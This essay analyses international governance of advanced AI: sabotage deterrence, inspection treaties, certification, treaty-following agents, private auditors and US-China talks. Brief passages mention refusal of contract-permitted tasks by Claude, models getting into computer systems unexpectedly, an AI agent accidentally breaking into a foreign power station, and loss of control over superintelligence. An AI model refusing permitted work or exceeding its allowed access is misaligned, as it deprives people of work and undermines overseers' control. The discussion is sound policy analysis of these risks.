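A larger economy could pull further ahead of a smaller one if growth speeds up with size, as it might once AI systems and robots can build more of themselves and do the research that improves them. Suppose two economies start at 2 and 1, and each grows every year by 10 per cent multiplied by its current size. In the first year the larger one grows by 20 per cent and the smaller by 10. After five years the larger economy is more than four and a half times the size of the other, and after six it is seven times the size. If both instead grew by 3 per cent a year, the larger would stay twice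 the size of the smaller.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In practice, ideas leak across borders, and the leader may depend on foreign suppliers for machines or minerals, which would slow it down or force it to share.

A domestic ban on coups doesn't help here because it doesn't cover getting rich. Countries handle private fortunes with taxes and competition law, but no global authority can tax countries. The leading country could promise early to share its gains, but the promise would be less reliable once nobody could enforce it. Other countries therefore have reason to ask for shares in AI companies, or a secure role in the supply chain, while they still have something to offer.

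### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears a rival's lead can try to catch up or try to stop the rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss the second option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that other states would fear a state close to building superintelligence, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everybody. The paper considers large AI projects hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. Rivals would therefore watch such a project and sabotage it if it went too far, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open attacks. Every government can foresee this, so none would make a bid for dominance. The paper calls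 this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

This is partly a prediction, since they think governments are already in this position. To make it safer, they recommend that governments make clear in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is rushing to build superintelligence.

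VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, said in November 2026 that he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, a rival state could have as much reason to fear an accident as to fear conquest.

### Should states be allowed this kind of self-help?

Within a country, the law forbids people to wreck a dangerous workshop, both because the police can deal with it and because frightened people make mistakes and start feuds. There are no police above states, so only the second reason applies to them, and a feud between nuclear powers could be far worse than one between individuals.

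International law mostly forbids the sabotage as well. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain had no right even to sweep mines from Albanian waters by itself. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence after an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. A government might claim necessity, but it would have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work.

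At least the proposal isn't a double standard. An American who accepts that the United States may sabotage a Chinese project has to accept that China may sabotage an American one, and the three authors expect both. People in small countries have the best complaint. Their governments couldn't deter anybody in this way, and companies already rent or build data centres in places such as Malaysia and Abu Dhabi. People living near one could die in an attack meant to frighten a government on another continent.

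Critics mostly doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, defence analysts who replied in a 2025 RAND commentary, think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an obvious attack. With AI, a state would have to sabotage its rival before any harm occurred, when the rival had only trained a better model. There is no obvious point at which a better model becomes a bid for dominance.

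The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't observe rivals' AI projects well enough for the threat of sabotage to be reliable. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a new technique that doubles what engineers can get out of it. A government could miss such an improvement and act too late, or overestimate a harmless project, such as a shopping assistant, and start a war.

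Sabotage may not even delay a project for long, because a developer can keep copies of a model somewhere safe, and the victim may try harder afterwards. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi programme, concluded that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret effort to build a weapon. A state whose AI project was sabotaged might similarly move its data centres under a mountain, where they would be harder to attack but also harder for safety inspectors to visit.

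In an article with Adam Khoja, Hendrycks replies that deterrence can work without perfect information or precise limits, and that the alternatives are worse. Governments did live with a lot of ambiguity during the Cold War, but they also came close to disaster several times, and they had hotlines and arms treaties as well as threats. Sabotage of AI projects seems quite likely if a government gets frightened enough, and the critics don't prove otherwise. But they give good reasons not to count on the threat of it for safety.

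### Five approaches to order between states

A government worried about a rival's project would usually be better off having it inspected than sabotaging it. Someone has to send the inspectors, which raises the domestic analogy again. Suganami sorted plans for world order from 1814 to 1945 into five main approaches, each with a different position on the analogy, and these approaches are also useful for sorting plans for AI.

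The legal school keeps states independent but wants stronger law between them, with courts or other bodies to apply it. The diplomatic school, to which Bull belongs, distrusts the comparison with life inside a country and relies on negotiation, custom and the balance of power. Federalists want a government above the states. Democratic confederalists would keep the states but have common bodies represent peoples as well as governments. Welfare internationalists want agencies that provide particular services across borders, as a welfare state does at home. They hope that people who cooperate on practical jobs will have less to fight about.

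Few plans for AI fit only one of these. Democratic confederalism has the least influence at present, although it takes most seriously the complaint that people abroad have no vote. A world assembly of citizens, for example, could set limits on frontier models. If seats were given out by population, India and China would together hold about a third. If each country had the same number, a few thousand people in Tuvalu would have as many seats as all of India. Either way, governments would have to carry out the assembly's decisions, so Bull would expect a powerful government to ignore any it disliked.

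### Inspectors and a treaty

People have proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since at least 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested one. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its most important task comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. The five countries that already had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate about disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes AI equivalents of both the agency and the treaty.

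The idea of a common authority belongs mainly to the legal school. Its nuclear precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, resembles domestic gun licensing, except that five states may keep their weapons because they had them first. AI inspectors would probably visit large data centres and check what customers were training there. They would have to do so before or during training, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

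IAEA inspectors can't arrest anyone. When the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports to the Security Council, where five nuclear powers each have a veto. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a weapon in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s, and the inspections probably deserve some of the credit.

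Bull's point about the inequality of states is a serious problem for an AI version. The United States and China would almost certainly be among the countries that kept their frontier models, and nobody could make them submit to inspection. Everybody else would give up something valuable in return for promises. The treaty might still be worth having if the main danger were dozens of governments building dangerous systems, but it would do much less about a race between the leading two.

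### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different bargain in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI, check whether each jurisdiction enforced them, and certify those that did. Companies would still answer to their own regulators. Members would refuse imports that contained AI from an uncertified jurisdiction or whose supply chains used it. They could also refuse to sell that jurisdiction the chips and other inputs it needed for AI.

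The model is based partly on aviation, where a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but other governments enforce the standards. In January 2014 the American aviation regulator decided that India's supervision fell short of the international standards. Indian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until India had fixed the problems, which took a little over a year.

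The proposal is modelled on domestic certification, such as hygiene certificates for restaurants, but is enforced through customs controls. It combines the legal school's rules with the welfare internationalists' preference for a single-purpose agency. It also avoids Bull's main objection because it needs no power above the states, only enough states with large markets that are willing to act together.

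Imports are a difficulty, however. Customs officers can recognise an aeroplane, but they will find it hard to tell which goods contain AI if businesses everywhere use it to design shoes and write invoices. A government that wants to protect its own shoemakers will be tempted to say that imported shoes do. Poor countries could also fail the audit because they can't afford inspectors. Country B in the earlier example, which wants safety tests but has nobody to run them, would lose trade unless the members paid to train its staff.

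Trager and his colleagues left military AI out of their proposal, which makes agreement easier. But it also lets a government keep its certificate while building the military AI its neighbours fear most.

### AI agents that keep treaties

Some legal scholars want to build part of the enforcement into the AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for "law-following" agents, which would refuse illegal instructions. Matthijs Maas has helped extend the idea to treaties. Two governments would agree on a treaty and use only agents trained to obey it. An agent running a naval drone, for instance, would refuse an order to enter waters the treaty had closed.

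This is a new answer to Hobbes's worry about keeping rules that others may break. If each side could check that the other's agents would refuse, neither would have to trust the other's leaders. They wouldn't need a world police force, so Bull's objections to a common power wouldn't apply.

But checking is very hard. A government would have to show a rival that the model it had tested was the model running in the drone, and that nobody had retrained it since. Few armies would let a foreign inspector that close. Treaties are also vague, often deliberately, because that was the only way to get both sides to sign. Somebody would have to decide what an ambiguous clause meant before the agents could follow it. If each government trained its agents on its own reading, the old dispute would continue between agents that act faster than people.

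Military commanders would object too. The Pentagon's lawyers persuaded an appeals court that Claude might refuse tasks the contract allowed, and a treaty-following weapon would refuse some tasks by design. For now the idea looks more practical for civilian agents, such as those that browse the web for a company. Governments could agree to bar these agents from breaking into one another's computers.

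### Private auditors

Companies can follow common rules across borders without waiting for governments. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments decide what results they want and license private firms to regulate AI companies. Each AI company would have to pay a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The arrangement borrows from financial auditing. It fits none of Suganami's schools well, because they all give the main role to governments or peoples.

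American policy has moved some way in this direction. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge with the Trump administration to strengthen their internal oversight. After a meeting in early December, the White House said in a statement quoted by Sputnik that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also agreed to publish a timetable for technical controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

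The pledge is voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay their auditors. Accounting has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001. A licence that the government could withdraw, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would help.

Private rules can spread quickly because the same few companies serve customers in many countries. A French hospital that uses an American model would benefit from a good audit in San Francisco. But the six signatories are all American, so the pledge doesn't bind their Chinese competitors. An auditor also can't restrain a state, because a government that wanted a dangerous model for its army could dismiss the auditor.

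### The case against a common authority

An authority that could stop every government from building a dangerous model would have to inspect every large data centre and overpower any state that refused. That would give it the kind of unchecked power that makes a coup frightening. AI strengthens Bull's worry about liberty under a world government. Empires have often fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying, but a world authority with enough machines might not need soldiers.

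Such an authority could also come about by accident. Several governments might set up a joint laboratory to share costs, as welfare internationalists would recommend. If the laboratory built superintelligence first, its governing board could, for the reasons Forethought gives, become a world government that nobody had voted for.

A more ordinary objection is that regulators at home rely on a lot of goodwill. Most companies accept a ruling they dislike because they expect to live under the same courts and parliament for years and think the system is roughly fair. States that suspect each other of planning sabotage don't have this kind of relationship. An institution copied from domestic regulation could therefore fail when it was most needed, leaving the governments that had relied on it worse off than those that hadn't.

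These are very strong arguments against the federalist plans and against giving one body a monopoly of frontier AI. They are much weaker against certification or a duty to warn, which leave power with many governments. They have moderate force against an inspectorate, which its designers could make safer by forbidding it to own the models it inspects. Dividing power in this way makes enforcement slower and less certain. That seems acceptable unless a single reckless project could kill everyone, in which case even people who dislike world government would have to reconsider.

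### What the United States and China have accepted

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have shown how much common authority they will tolerate. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI during trade talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

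At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

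Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides also planned to share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which is a much narrower restriction.

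VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's account mentioned no specific limits on weapons, and asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

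Oral understandings can still matter. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding, if it holds, covers more. But armies want AI largely because it is fast, and a person who has two seconds to approve a target has little control over the decision. In September the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

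This is the diplomatic school in practice. The governments will talk, exchange warnings and state a principle, but they have not accepted inspectors, a court or a limit on what either may build. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and at the summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Bull would probably have been less disappointed than a lawyer, since rivals who warn each other of accidents are already following a common rule with no authority above them to enforce it.

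The incident channel could be the most useful part, particularly if governments start to threaten one another's AI projects. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power station by accident would look much like a saboteur. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the channel to deal with cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

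Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the same outlet that both governments would first need domestic laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share.
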